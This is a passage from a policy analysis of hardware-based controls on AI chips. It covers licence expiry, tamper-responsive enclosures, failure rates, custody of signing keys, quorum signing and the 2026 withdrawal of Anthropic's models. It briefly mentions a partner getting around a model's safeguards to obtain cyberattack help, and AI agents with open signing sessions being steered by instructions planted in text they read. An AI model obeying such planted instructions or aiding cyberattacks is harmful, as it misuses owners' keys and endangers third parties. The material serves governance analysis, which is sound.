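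| Attestation | Private key; code that hashes and signs | Maker's list of genuine keys; a verifier | Root of trust |
| Location ping | Code that answers outside messages | Landmark servers and their operator; investigators | Attestation key, network |
| Sealed enclosure | Sensors; backup power; a way to erase keys or disable the chip | Enclosure maker; inspectors; approved repairers | Power, its own firmware |

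Suppose a cooling pump fails and the temperature inside an enclosure jumps. The sensors classify this as an attack and erase the chip's attestation key. The chip can no longer sign its replies to location pings, so the regulator's system does not renew its licence. A week later the chip stops, even though every layer worked as intended.

Network trouble could have a similar effect. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when a reply is too slow to rule out a restricted country, regulators could assume the chip is there. They also warn that attackers could flood landmark servers with traffic. Neither problem stops any work if a failed ping only prompts an official to ask questions, but if licences depend on pings, an attack on a few servers in Singapore could eventually stop chips across the region.

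O'Gara and colleagues propose linking several anti-tamper systems so that they check and trigger each other, which would stop an attacker from studying them one at a time. But the link would also make it harder for designers to test each system separately, and a false alarm in one could set off the rest.

Most of the risk to availability comes from the three layers that can stop a chip directly: the licence check, an enclosure that disables the chip, and updates the chip must install to keep running. Meters, attestation and pings can stop a chip only if its licence depends on them.

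### How much of this exists?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for readiness. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Some have different ratings for their simple and advanced versions. The parts of the stack that it covers rate as follows:

| Rating | Meaning | Parts of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | None |
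| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software; commercial attestation |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip meters; licences enforced by hardware; sealed guarantee processors; attestation that can resist a state |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Approval of training runs by several parties |

The highest-rated mechanisms, such as cloud billing records, inspections and export controls, need no change to the chip. The survey also cites CNAS's estimate that on-chip mechanisms, once developed, would take another four years to be used widely enough. It warns governments not to pass rules that assume the unfinished mechanisms already work.

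The survey also compares three ways to build the meter, which would fail differently for an honest owner:

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness | Effect of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small blocks | An attacker has to defeat most of them | Exposed across the whole chip | One bad block can make the chip's results wrong |
| One guarantee processor | Easier to shield | Single point of failure | The chip may lose its connection to other chips |
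| Existing performance counters | Cheapest, because they are already on the chip | Software can reach them | A wrong reading, but the chip keeps working |

The survey favours existing counters for near-term domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. According to the survey, 40,000 transistors are probably too few for each small block, because protecting against voltage attacks and against leaks through power use takes up space. Ten thousand blocks of four times that size would use only 2% of an H100's transistors, but each would be a more complicated circuit with more ways to fail.

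### How small risks add up

Petrie's design is strong because an attacker must defeat most of the blocks, but an honest owner needs all of them to work. Suppose each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in the locked state during the chip's life. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. A data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 of them.

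Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use, but says chipmakers can reduce the risk with methods they already use for other circuits. Factory tests should catch blocks that are faulty from the start, though not ones that wear out later. A designer could also assign two blocks to each function and let either one permit it. With 5,000 such pairs, the chance of losing a chip would fall to about one in 200 million if the two blocks in each pair fail independently. But an attacker would then need to defeat only 5,000 blocks instead of 10,000.

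Small risks add up in the same way in large training jobs, because the chips work in step and losing one interrupts them all. If each of 100,000 chips has a 10^-5 chance per day of a wrongful lockout, the chance of at least one lockout that day is 1 − (1 − 10^-5)^100,000, or about 63%.

| Daily chance of lockout per chip | Days interrupted with 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
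|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If six layers each had a one-in-100,000 chance, the job would stop about six times a day on average.

Large training jobs already stop often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about 47 times a day, so one wrongful lockout a day would add about 2% more interruptions. Developers save copies of the model regularly, so when a chip breaks they can bring in a spare and continue from the last copy. They could do the same for a locked chip, as long as lockouts are independent of each other, because spares don't help if the same fault locks them too.

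### When everything fails at once

On 6 December 2018, mobile networks in several countries failed at the same time. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) gave the main cause as an expired certificate in two versions of its network software. A certificate is a signed file that authenticates a key or a piece of software, normally until a fixed date. In Japan, the fault affected all of SoftBank's Ericsson packet switches, and customers across the country had no 4G service for almost four and a half hours. In Britain, it cut off about 30 million O2 customers, according to Packt Hub, a technology site.

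SoftBank's *Apology for mobile communication service troubles* (2018) says that the software had run for nine months before it failed, and that operators in 11 countries had the same problem at the same time. A trial on a few machines would not have revealed the fault unless engineers had set the clocks forward. SoftBank recovered by returning to an older version of the software, which rollback protection might prevent on an AI chip.

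A faulty update caused a large outage at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. A Google service that checks whether customers' requests comply with policy received a new policy with some blank fields. The data spread worldwide within seconds, and the checking program crashed wherever it tried to read them. In its incident report, which Ventrata (2025) reprinted, Google said that the new code lacked proper error handling and a switch that would have let engineers turn it on one region at a time. Google described the faulty feature as "unexercised", according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

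The computers that did customers' work still worked, but requests could not get past the check. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* quotes Google's first account, in which engineers bypassed the check and most regions recovered within two hours. The whole incident lasted 7 hours and 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). A licensed AI chip could not let its owner bypass a faulty check this way, because a smuggler would use the same bypass.

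Isolated machines may also be unable to get a fix. In March 2025, an expired certificate disabled Google's second-generation Chromecast, a television streaming device first sold in 2015. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* (2025) reports that the devices had to stay online to get the repair. Staff at a data centre with no internet connection would have to bring in the new firmware by hand, and some chips might need working firmware before they could load it.

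Petrie's licences avoid one of these problems because they count clock cycles and have no expiry date, but the servers that sign and deliver them would probably still use ordinary certificates. To cover interruptions, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

Longer licences don't help after a power cut, though, because the allowance in Petrie's main block design returns to zero when the chip loses power. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks on each would need a billion new licences before it could fully restart. A signing machine producing 10,000 a second would take about 28 hours. Ten machines could finish in under three hours, but each would need access to the signing key, which would give thieves more places to steal it from.

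If every copy of the signing key were lost, the chips would stop working permanently once their licences ran out. Petrie's design builds the matching public key into the circuit, so nobody can replace it. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the signing key in several places.

### When an enclosure mistakes a fault for an attack

The response to suspected tampering could be mild or severe. The enclosure might erase the keys that protect a customer's data, and the owner could then reload the data and continue. It might instead erase a key that the chip needs to start, or burn fuses to disable the chip permanently. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss acid, nanothermite (a thin reactive layer that burns through the circuits), and a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip.

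Sensitive alarms are difficult to use on an AI chip because its temperature can change quickly with its work and power supplies sometimes fail. Petrie and Aarne describe sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage changes, temperature and the speed of temperature changes. They suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one central alarm. But each extra sensor adds another possible source of false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent many of these, but would also let an attacker succeed by disabling all but one.

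Suppose each enclosure holds one chip, destroys it when the alarm goes off, and has a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average. With 100,000 enclosures, there would be about 100 false alarms a year. At $30,000 a chip, the losses would be about $3 million a year, a small share of the $3 billion that all the chips cost. That expense is tolerable if the alarms are independent, but a heatwave or a faulty batch of sensors could set off thousands of them in an afternoon.

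The sensors also need power when the chip is off, including during shipping. When a backup battery runs low, the enclosure can either stop monitoring, which would let tampering go undetected, or erase its secrets, even if no one has tampered with it. Another design derives a key from the enclosure's physical properties, so opening the enclosure destroys the key. This design needs no battery while the chip is off, but those properties must be stable enough that ordinary ageing doesn't destroy the key too.

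Broken chips that can't be repaired may reduce availability more than false alarms do. According to Petrie and Aarne, a sealed rack would be quicker to develop than a separate enclosure for each chip, but it is more likely to contain a chip that breaks. They suggest including spares. If 5% of chips failed permanently each year and nobody could open the rack, a rack of 72 would lose about 13 in four years. To have 72 still working after four years, the owner would need to start with about 88, or 22% more.

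Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, at 5% where regulations require the hardware, and at 20% with high-level support. The extra cost of the sealed rack in this example would exceed 20%. Letting approved technicians open the racks would reduce the cost, but someone would have to supervise them.

### The case for tamper-evident hardware

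*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips don't need to be tamper-proof, and bases this on what different attackers can do:

- **Companies avoiding fees or reports** would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Existing protections could stop much of this if makers apply them properly.
- **Well-funded groups** could also disturb a chip's voltage or measure its power use to steal a key, but probably only on selected chips.
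- **States** could edit a chip's circuits in a specialist laboratory, though doing so for thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The greater danger is a state that secretly alters a whole production run before anyone seals the chips.

The survey concludes that the hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups. If a state attacks its own chips, the hardware should leave evidence for inspectors to find. Similarly, the IAEA cannot physically prevent a country from breaking a seal on nuclear material, but it can discover that the seal is broken.

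A false alarm also does much less harm with a tamper-evident enclosure. Petrie and Aarne say such an enclosure would probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, so a false alarm would lead to an inspection instead of an unusable chip. They also describe a middle option, in which chips regularly send an "all OK" signal and inspectors investigate any that stop.

This works between countries that have agreed to inspections, but it is much less useful against smuggling, because no inspector will see the broken seal on a chip in a secret data centre. A government that wants smuggled chips to stop working has to accept some risk that honest owners' chips will stop too.

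### Do the usual replies hold up?

Secure boot, attestation and sealed security modules already ship in commercial products, which is good evidence that makers can produce each part reliably. However, O'Gara and colleagues caution that these parts would become more attractive targets in an AI chip.

Commercial customers can also recover from a false alarm in ways that the owner of a controlled chip could not. A bank can keep an encrypted backup of its security module's keys and load them into a replacement module. A chip's attestation key should never leave the chip, so there is no backup. The maker would have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chip and give it a new key.

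RAND's slowdown to 1% of normal speed would help someone with a few independent chips. A hospital scan that normally takes one second would still finish in nearly two minutes. A large training job would benefit much less. Its chips wait for each other at every step, so one slow chip could make the whole job up to 100 times slower until the operator removed it.

A grace period would protect large jobs better. If a chip kept running at full speed for two weeks after its licence expired, the issuer would have time to repair a broken server. A smuggler would also get two extra weeks from each stolen chip, but only once. That seems a small loss compared with an expired certificate stopping every data centre at once. A grace period would not help if the fault were in the chip's own licence-checking code.

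The complexity objection is weakest against small, fixed designs. Engineers can test a short licence check far more thoroughly than a guarantee processor with changing rules, and they may be able to prove some of the check's properties. The tests must cover rare events, such as a power cut during a renewal or a counter reaching its maximum. When thousands of blocks use the same design, a mistake in it affects them all. Petrie would use several designs to limit the damage from a security flaw, but engineers would then have more designs to test. If each design controlled essential functions, a shutdown fault in any one could still stop the chip.

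### What changes when AI finds more flaws?

AI tools now find software flaws quickly, and organisations are hurrying to repair them before attackers can use them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that this race can also cause problems. It describes failures in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA that appeared to come from updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said there was no sign that the latest outages were linked or malicious, and the outages do not show that AI-found flaws caused any particular failure. But former security officials also warned, in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of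 downtime.

More frequent updates would be especially risky for chips that must install every one. Suppose each update has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly stopping the chips. The chance of at least one such failure in five years is about 2% with four updates a year and about 23% with one a week.

Makers can reduce the danger by updating a few chips first and waiting for problems to appear, which Google said would have caught its faulty code. However, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs and then attack the chips that have not yet been updated. A chip could also keep its previous firmware available until the new version had worked for, say, a month. During that month, the owner could go back to the old version if the new one failed, as SoftBank did, but could also go back to it to exploit a known flaw.

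The surge therefore makes existing commercial use a weaker argument for the components. A long record of normal operation is less evidence of a component's security when new tools can find flaws that people missed for years, and a flaw in a widely used component would affect every chip that contains it. Grace periods also become more valuable, because servers that need frequent patches will probably fail more often.

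The reply about small designs is the strongest, because developers can use the same AI tools to search the code before they make the chip. A short check with few inputs leaves less for the tools to find and may rarely need a patch. But if the check is built into the circuit, a flaw discovered five years later will remain in every chip. That would mainly harm the regulator if the flaw lets owners avoid the licence, but if it lets an outsider trigger a shutdown, owners would have to isolate or replace their chips.

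## Who holds the remaining keys, and how could they be stolen or misused?

Fixed caps and outside detection can work without any signing keys. The other designs for AI chips need at least one of these:

- a licence-signing key, which approves more running time and would normally belong to a regulator
- a firmware-signing key, which approves the software that runs the chip and belongs to the chipmaker
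- an attestation root, the maker's key or list that tells outsiders which chips are genuine, and on which location checks also depend
- a rule-update key, which changes what a guarantee processor or an adjustable bandwidth limit allows, and might belong to the exporter or to a group of governments

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) describe a system in which people affected by an AI agent decide how much computing it may use, and a signed chip licence enforces the decision. They point out that whoever holds the signing key "is the governance authority", regardless of the voting rules. Petrie's paper on security blocks treats the question of who authorises chips as out of scope.

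### What happens if someone gets a key

| Key | Theft | Destruction of every copy | Insider abuse | Legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-signing | Smuggled chips can run; no data exposed | Every chip stops when its licences run out | An official sells licences or blocks an honest owner's renewals | A government orders the issuer to refuse a company or country |
| Firmware-signing | Thief can remove limits, disable chips or copy their data | No repairs; chips stop only if updates are compulsory | An employee hides a backdoor in a signed release | The maker signs a special version for one customer, perhaps in secret |
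| Attestation root | Fake chips pass as genuine and send false reports | Nobody can certify new chips; old ones still report | An employee certifies a key that belongs to no real chip | The maker certifies a government's fake chips |
| Rule-update | Thief can loosen, tighten or add rules | Rules freeze; chips that need regular updates lock | Officials write a rule aimed at one owner | A state orders its signatory to approve or block a change |
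| Clipper's escrow keys, for comparison | Thief can decrypt calls | Wiretaps fail; calls continue | An official listens without a warrant | A court or government orders the agencies to release a key |

Theft was the main danger with escrow keys. If a licence key is stolen, the exporter loses control of the chips, but no data is exposed and honest owners can carry on as before. Destroying the key is worse for owners, because every chip that depends on it eventually stops working. A regulator could guard against sabotage by keeping several copies in different places, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

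The firmware key is the most dangerous of the four, because a thief could use it to unlock chips, disable them or steal their data. A smuggler with the key could load forged firmware onto chips already in their possession. To attack someone else's chips, a thief would also have to break into the owner's data centre or the maker's update servers.

In Petrie's firmware design, whoever holds the firmware key can also bypass the licence check by signing new firmware that omits it. Five governments could guard the licence key perfectly and still lose control if one employee of the chipmaker signed such firmware. Petrie warns of this kind of attack. Security blocks avoid it by building the regulator's public key into the circuit.

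That choice makes a theft harder to repair. In 2011, thieves stole the secret numbers behind login tokens sold by the security company RSA. Abelson and colleagues rank the breach among the most serious of its time because it undermined other organisations' security. RSA offered customers new tokens. Nobody can change a public key built into an AI chip's circuits, so the maker would have to replace the chip itself, which costs perhaps $30,000. If the public key were in firmware, the maker could replace the key with an update, but a smuggler would refuse to install the update.

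A theft might also go unnoticed. If a chip's attestation report listed more used licences than the regulator had issued, the regulator would know that someone was forging them, but smuggled chips would send no such reports.

### Does a renewal schedule allow safer storage?

Abelson and colleagues thought police needed access too quickly for keys to be kept offline or split. Their 1997 study had found that every escrow system needed secret keys that were both highly sensitive and constantly available. Licences can be issued on a schedule, so this objection should be weaker for AI chips.

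Petrie's firmware design would allow the signing key to stay locked away for most of the month. A million chips with 30-day licences need a million signatures a month, which a machine producing 10,000 a second would finish in under two minutes. Officials could meet once a month to unlock the key, sign the next batch and lock the key away again.

ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, already follows a similar routine. About four times a year, it holds a ceremony to use the master key that protects the domain name system. At least three of the seven officers assigned to the site must attend. In February 2020, a jammed safe delayed a ceremony by four days, but the existing signatures had not expired. That April, as the pandemic restricted travel, ICANN signed enough material to last nine months.

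Security blocks fit this routine badly, because the regulator can't sign a licence until the block has generated its random number. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, and two licences a day for each block, the regulator would need to sign about 231,000 licences a second. Even monthly licences would require about 3,900 signatures a second. A key used this often has to stay online, so the design that best resists physical tampering with the chip leaves its signing key more exposed.

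One signature could cover many random numbers if each block also checked a short chain of hashes linking its own number to the signed batch. For ten billion numbers, the chain would need 34 hashes. This would make scheduled signing practical again for routine renewals, but a data centre restarting after a power cut could not wait for the next monthly signing.

Firmware keys have to be available at short notice. When researchers find a serious flaw, the maker may have only hours to sign a repair before attackers exploit the flaw. The maker could still require three employees to approve each release, but it could not keep the key in a vault that opens four times a year.

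### How long should a licence last?

A longer licence protects honest owners from a broken server or a delayed ceremony, and gives a smuggler the same extra time. Suppose 2,400 chips, the number in the Malaysian smuggling case, disappear just after receiving new licences, with none in reserve. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the smuggler gets:

| Licence length | Longest outage a newly licensed chip survives | Computing the smuggler gets |
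|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 7 days | 7 days | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 30 days | 30 days | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 90 days | 90 days | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

With 30-day licences, the smuggler gets about three-quarters of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. Owners who renew on the last day get much less protection from outages than the table suggests. To be sure of working through a 30-day outage, a chip would need a second full licence in reserve, which would let a smuggler run it for up to 60 days.

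But the length of the licence may matter less than how soon someone notices that the chips are gone. If inspectors take 180 days to notice, a smuggler could keep renewing 30-day licences in the original buyer's name and run the chips for up to 210 days. Seven-day licences would reduce that to 187 days, only 11% less. Short licences are more useful against a theft that the owner reports at once, such as the hijacking of a lorry. The regulator could protect chips in transit more simply by withholding their first licence until they arrive.

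Monthly licences seem better than daily ones for ordinary export controls. The extra risk from smuggling is modest if detection is slow anyway, and the regulator can keep its key offline between signings.

### Splitting the power to sign

With quorum signing, an approval is valid only if several independent parties sign it. Petrie suggests this for licences, perhaps with a requirement that two-thirds of the approved regulators sign. Suppose there are five holders, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing its key to a thief and a separate 1% chance of losing it permanently. The number of signatures required decides which danger is greater:

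| Signatures needed | Yearly chance that thieves can forge licences | Yearly chance that lost keys stop licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

The figures for a three-of-five scheme look excellent only if the holders fail independently. The holders won't if all five buy the same signing device and someone finds a flaw in it, or if they all answer to one government. Clipper divided its keys between two agencies, both in the US executive branch. According to a National Academies account, Blaze said that Clipper's central key database "amplified the risks extraordinarily" despite the division.

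Clipper's agents also had to combine the two shares into a complete unit key before they could use it, which created another secret that could be stolen. In a signing quorum, each party can sign separately and keep its own key. The chip then checks several signatures, or a single one they produced jointly.

Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With 100 batches of 10,000, a stolen key would free at most 10,000 chips. If the maker also mixed the batches before selling them, a company with 50,000 chips would have only about 500 that responded to any one key. This helps only if the keys are stored separately, since a thief who broke into a shared store could take all 100.

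### Signing devices and public logs

A hardware security module is a sealed device that stores a key and signs files without letting the key out. This makes the key hard to copy, but an intruder may be able to misuse it without a copy. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) studies AI agents that use such devices to sign software and documents. Once a signing session is open, the device can't distinguish a genuine request from one that an attacker has planted in text the agent read.

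In 2011, an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites. DigiNotar kept its keys in hardware security modules, but the intruder still obtained at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. The company was bankrupt within months. An intruder in a regulator's licensing system could likewise submit a million false applications. The regulator's signing module could limit the damage by refusing to sign more than one licence per chip per month, so an intruder could not give a smuggled chip years of running time in one night.

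After DigiNotar, browser makers began requiring public logs of website certificates, so that a company can notice when someone issues one in its name. A chip could similarly refuse any licence or firmware that lacked signed proof that it was in a public log. Someone who stole the licence key would then have to either add the forged licence to the log, where others might notice it, or steal the log's key as well. The log could list hashes to avoid revealing how many chips each company has.

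A log would be especially useful against secret legal orders. SecurityWeek reports that British law forbids anyone who receives a warrant for an encryption key from disclosing the warrant. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from Britain in February 2025 without explaining why, and SecurityWeek says a secret demand was almost certainly the reason. If a government ordered a chipmaker to sign special firmware for one customer, the chipmaker might be unable to disclose the order, but researchers could see an unexplained entry in the log.

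A log of signatures can't reveal a refusal, however, because a regulator that refuses a licence signs nothing. The log could expose that kind of abuse only if it also recorded applications and how long each one waited.

### Can the holder destroy the key?

Apple tried a more permanent solution with Cloud Key Vault, a system it described in August 2016 that lets iPhone users recover information stored on Apple's servers. Hardware security modules check the user's code and allow only a few wrong guesses. Apple said that after setting up the modules, it had put the access cards needed to reprogram them through a blender, so nobody at the company could change the modules to allow unlimited guesses.

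The computer security specialist Matt Tait argued that a modified version of Apple's vault could give police access to locked phones without the usual risks. The "Keys Under Doormats" group replied in *Exceptional Access* (Landau 2016) that Apple's vault was of limited value to attackers because only the user could recover the data. In Tait's version, a device at Apple could open any phone brought to it. They warned that states would try to coerce a technician, force Apple to hand over a device, or extract the device's master keys, and that China might insist on having its own device. They added that hardware security modules are rarely perfect.

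Destroying a key works only if nobody will need it again, so it suits some chip keys better than others. A maker could certify a batch of chips, publish the list of their public keys and then destroy the key that certified them. Nobody could then add a fake chip to the batch, but the maker also could not issue a new identity to a repaired chip. Destroying a rule-update key would reassure buyers that nobody could add an off command, but it would also make any mistake in the rules permanent. Destroying a firmware key would prevent the maker from fixing firmware flaws, which AI tools are now finding in large numbers.

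The regulator has to keep the licence key for as long as it signs new licences. For Petrie's firmware design, it could sign five years of monthly licences in advance, 60 for each chip, and then destroy the key. A thief who copied the stored licences could run the chips they cover for the rest of the five years, but could not forge licences for other chips. With any of these methods, foreign buyers would also want to watch the key being destroyed, and would still have to trust that nobody had kept a copy.

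### What if the rightful holder is the problem?

These protections mostly guard against outsiders and dishonest employees. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, was more worried about the authority itself. In March 2024, Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* warned that customers at home and abroad would fear the US government unilaterally shutting down their computing clusters.

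Castro pointed out that American officials had raised the same fear about Chinese technology, including connected cars and cranes at US ports. Even close allies might refuse to give Washington that kind of power. Castro thought RAND's Fixed Set, which restricts communication between chips, would be much less controversial than a licence.

The comparison with cranes is a good one because the owner of a licensed chip would need a foreign government's approval to keep using it. Protecting the keys doesn't change this, because a government can refuse a licence without stealing or misusing a key. Quorum signing can even make refusal easier. If three of five holders must sign, three can stop every chip by refusing, and if all five must sign, one can.

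### Control by a group of states

Aarne and Petrie propose sharing the power among governments that don't trust each other. In the basic version for guarantee processors, every member of a small group of major states or blocs would have to sign each change to the rules, so no member could impose a new restriction alone. Smaller countries could form a bloc that shares one signature.

The alternative is a vote. If there were ten votes and a rule needed seven to pass, a country would need four to block it alone. With fewer, it might face a rule that slowed only the type of chip it used most, or the other countries might refuse to relent until it shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect powerful states to insist on a veto.

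For licences they suggest the opposite: a signature from any one major state would be enough, so chips would stop only if every one of those states refused to sign. This answers Castro's objection about unilateral shutdown, but it would not work for American export controls. China could license every chip smuggled into the country if it were a signatory, and Chinese buyers would have no protection from a shutdown if it were not.

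Shared control therefore makes sense only as part of an agreement to restrict AI everywhere. China would gain a say over chips more advanced than it can yet make, while the United States would give up an advantage. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments are unlikely to agree unless they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology. A country that is strong today but falling behind in AI might join sooner, in return for a lasting vote on how others use AI.

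### What would a deadlock do?

In Aarne and Petrie's example, each set of rules lasts three months, so that owners have to install the latest version. If the states can't agree on the next set, every chip locks when the current set expires. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign the next set.

To prevent this, a majority could be allowed to extend the old rules. But with three blocs, any two could refuse an extension until the third gave in to their demands. If a single signature were enough, nobody could block an extension to force concessions from the others. However, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones in its own data centres. Attestation would expose this on chips that report, though the state could claim to have lost the chips that don't.

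The permanent baseline firmware from the first flexHEG design would be a safer default. If negotiations failed, a hospital could still analyse scans on a small cluster while the largest training runs stopped. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would be very difficult to build into early versions.

They also consider an agreement that uses the chips only to verify what each country is doing. No chip would need a signature to keep running, so a deadlock would not stop any work. They think this would probably be more stable than enforced rules, because if one country cheated, the others could respond at once without first having to unlock their own chips.

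### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government recently showed how it might use a discretionary power over AI, without special hardware. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

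The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it immediately needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters require no public consultation, and the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic countered that the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

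The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter, which became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later, cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but restricted all foreign nationals. It also questions whether sending a prompt to a model and reading the reply counts as an export. A lawsuit followed on 23 June.

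Commerce then lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026). It dropped the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 began to return the next day, 19 days after the order.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's "voluntary" arrangements with AI companies are now compulsory in practice, because companies face the threat of being treated as Anthropic was. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been justified, but warns that secret decisions could let a president favour political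 allies or friendly companies. The government had still not published its rules in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the rules covered.

It is only one short case, and it concerned models on an American company's own servers, which the company could switch off when ordered. The government cannot switch off a chip already in Malaysia by sending a letter, but expiring licences would let it do so. If Commerce held the signing key, it could stop signing new licences without any company's cooperation.

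The length of the licence would determine how quickly such an order took effect. Suppose Commerce had stopped renewing licences for 19 days, the same length of time that Fable 5 was unavailable. With seven-day licences and none in reserve, every affected chip would have stopped within a week, before anyone had filed the lawsuit. With 30-day licences and renewal dates spread evenly over the month, about 63% would have stopped by the end of the 19 days. No chips would have stopped if each had also held another 30-day licence in reserve.

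A longer licence therefore protects an owner from technical faults and also gives them time to challenge a refusal to renew. That time is useful only if there is a court or other body to hear the challenge. Chandra and colleagues recommend that any halt be a pause for review, with due process, instead of an instant kill switch. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model. A law on chip licences could go further and require the regulator to keep renewing until a court had heard the case, though a suspected smuggler's chips would also keep running in the meantime.

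## How do the designs fare on the tests written for encryption access?

A law on chip controls would have to settle more than a right of appeal. Both supporters and opponents of exceptional access have written lists of conditions that any scheme should meet, and many of those conditions also make sense for AI chips.

### Four frameworks

"Keys Under Doormats" ends with 25 numbered points for legislators to settle before they draft a law. Abelson and colleagues group them under four headings:

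- **Scope** has nine questions, including which systems the law covers, whether researchers are exempt and whether a company could refuse to comply on human rights grounds.
- **Planning and design** has six points, on matters such as cost, testing and whether outsiders may review the technical details. One is a warning that flaws can take years to find. Researchers published a well-known security protocol in 1978, and nobody found the flaw in it until 1995.
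- **Deployment and operation** has six questions, including who certifies products and who is liable if the mechanism exposes everyone's data.
- **Evaluation** has four, including what would cause the programme to end.

The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) is meant to help policymakers judge any option, from a legal mandate to extra money for the police. The committee that wrote it asks eight questions:

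1. How well would the approach give investigators readable data at the scale, speed and reliability they want?
2. How would it affect the security of the data or device, and cybersecurity more broadly?
3. How would it affect the privacy, civil liberties and human rights of the people targeted and of others?
4. How would it affect commerce, competitiveness and innovation?
5. What would it cost, and who would pay?
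6. Is it consistent with existing law and other government priorities?
7. How would other countries affect it, and how would it affect them?
8. Could anyone evaluate and oversee it effectively over time?

The committee gives no scores and says that a flaw does not necessarily rule an option out.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) comes from a working group that included former FBI and NSA officials, privacy advocates, and two people who co-wrote "Keys Under Doormats". The group could not agree on whether the law should require access. It focused on data stored on mobile phones, where it thought agreement was most likely, and set eight principles. Access must solve a demonstrated police problem (law enforcement utility) without worsening disparities such as those of race or class (equity). A method for opening one phone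 must not work on any other (specificity) and must not noticeably weaken security for the public (focus). Police must get legal approval, such as a warrant (authorization), under standards that restrict the power appropriately, for example to serious crimes (limitation). Each use must leave a record that auditors can check, and the phone's user must eventually learn of it (auditability). The authorities must publish enough for policymakers and the public to supervise the system (transparency, evaluation and oversight).

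The fourth list comes from officials who want access. Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, wrote as technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Their six principles are:

1. Governments should seek access only with a legitimate need and legal authorisation, and only when it is the least intrusive option.
2. Investigators' methods have to evolve with technology.
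3. Governments can't expect to get access every time.
4. Access must be targeted, with no global key that unlocks any user's data.
5. Access must not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users.
6. Transparency is essential.

In *Written testimony of Chloe Squires, Director National Security, Home Office*, Squires said the British government was using these principles to frame its dealings with industry.

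### Eight shared tests

The four lists overlap enough to merge into eight tests:

- **Effectiveness.** Does the mechanism achieve its purpose at the scale needed, and how easily can people avoid it?
- **Security of others.** Could an attacker use it against people who have done nothing wrong?
- **Privacy.** What does it reveal, and about whom?
- **Limits on scale.** How many devices could one theft or one abuse of power affect?
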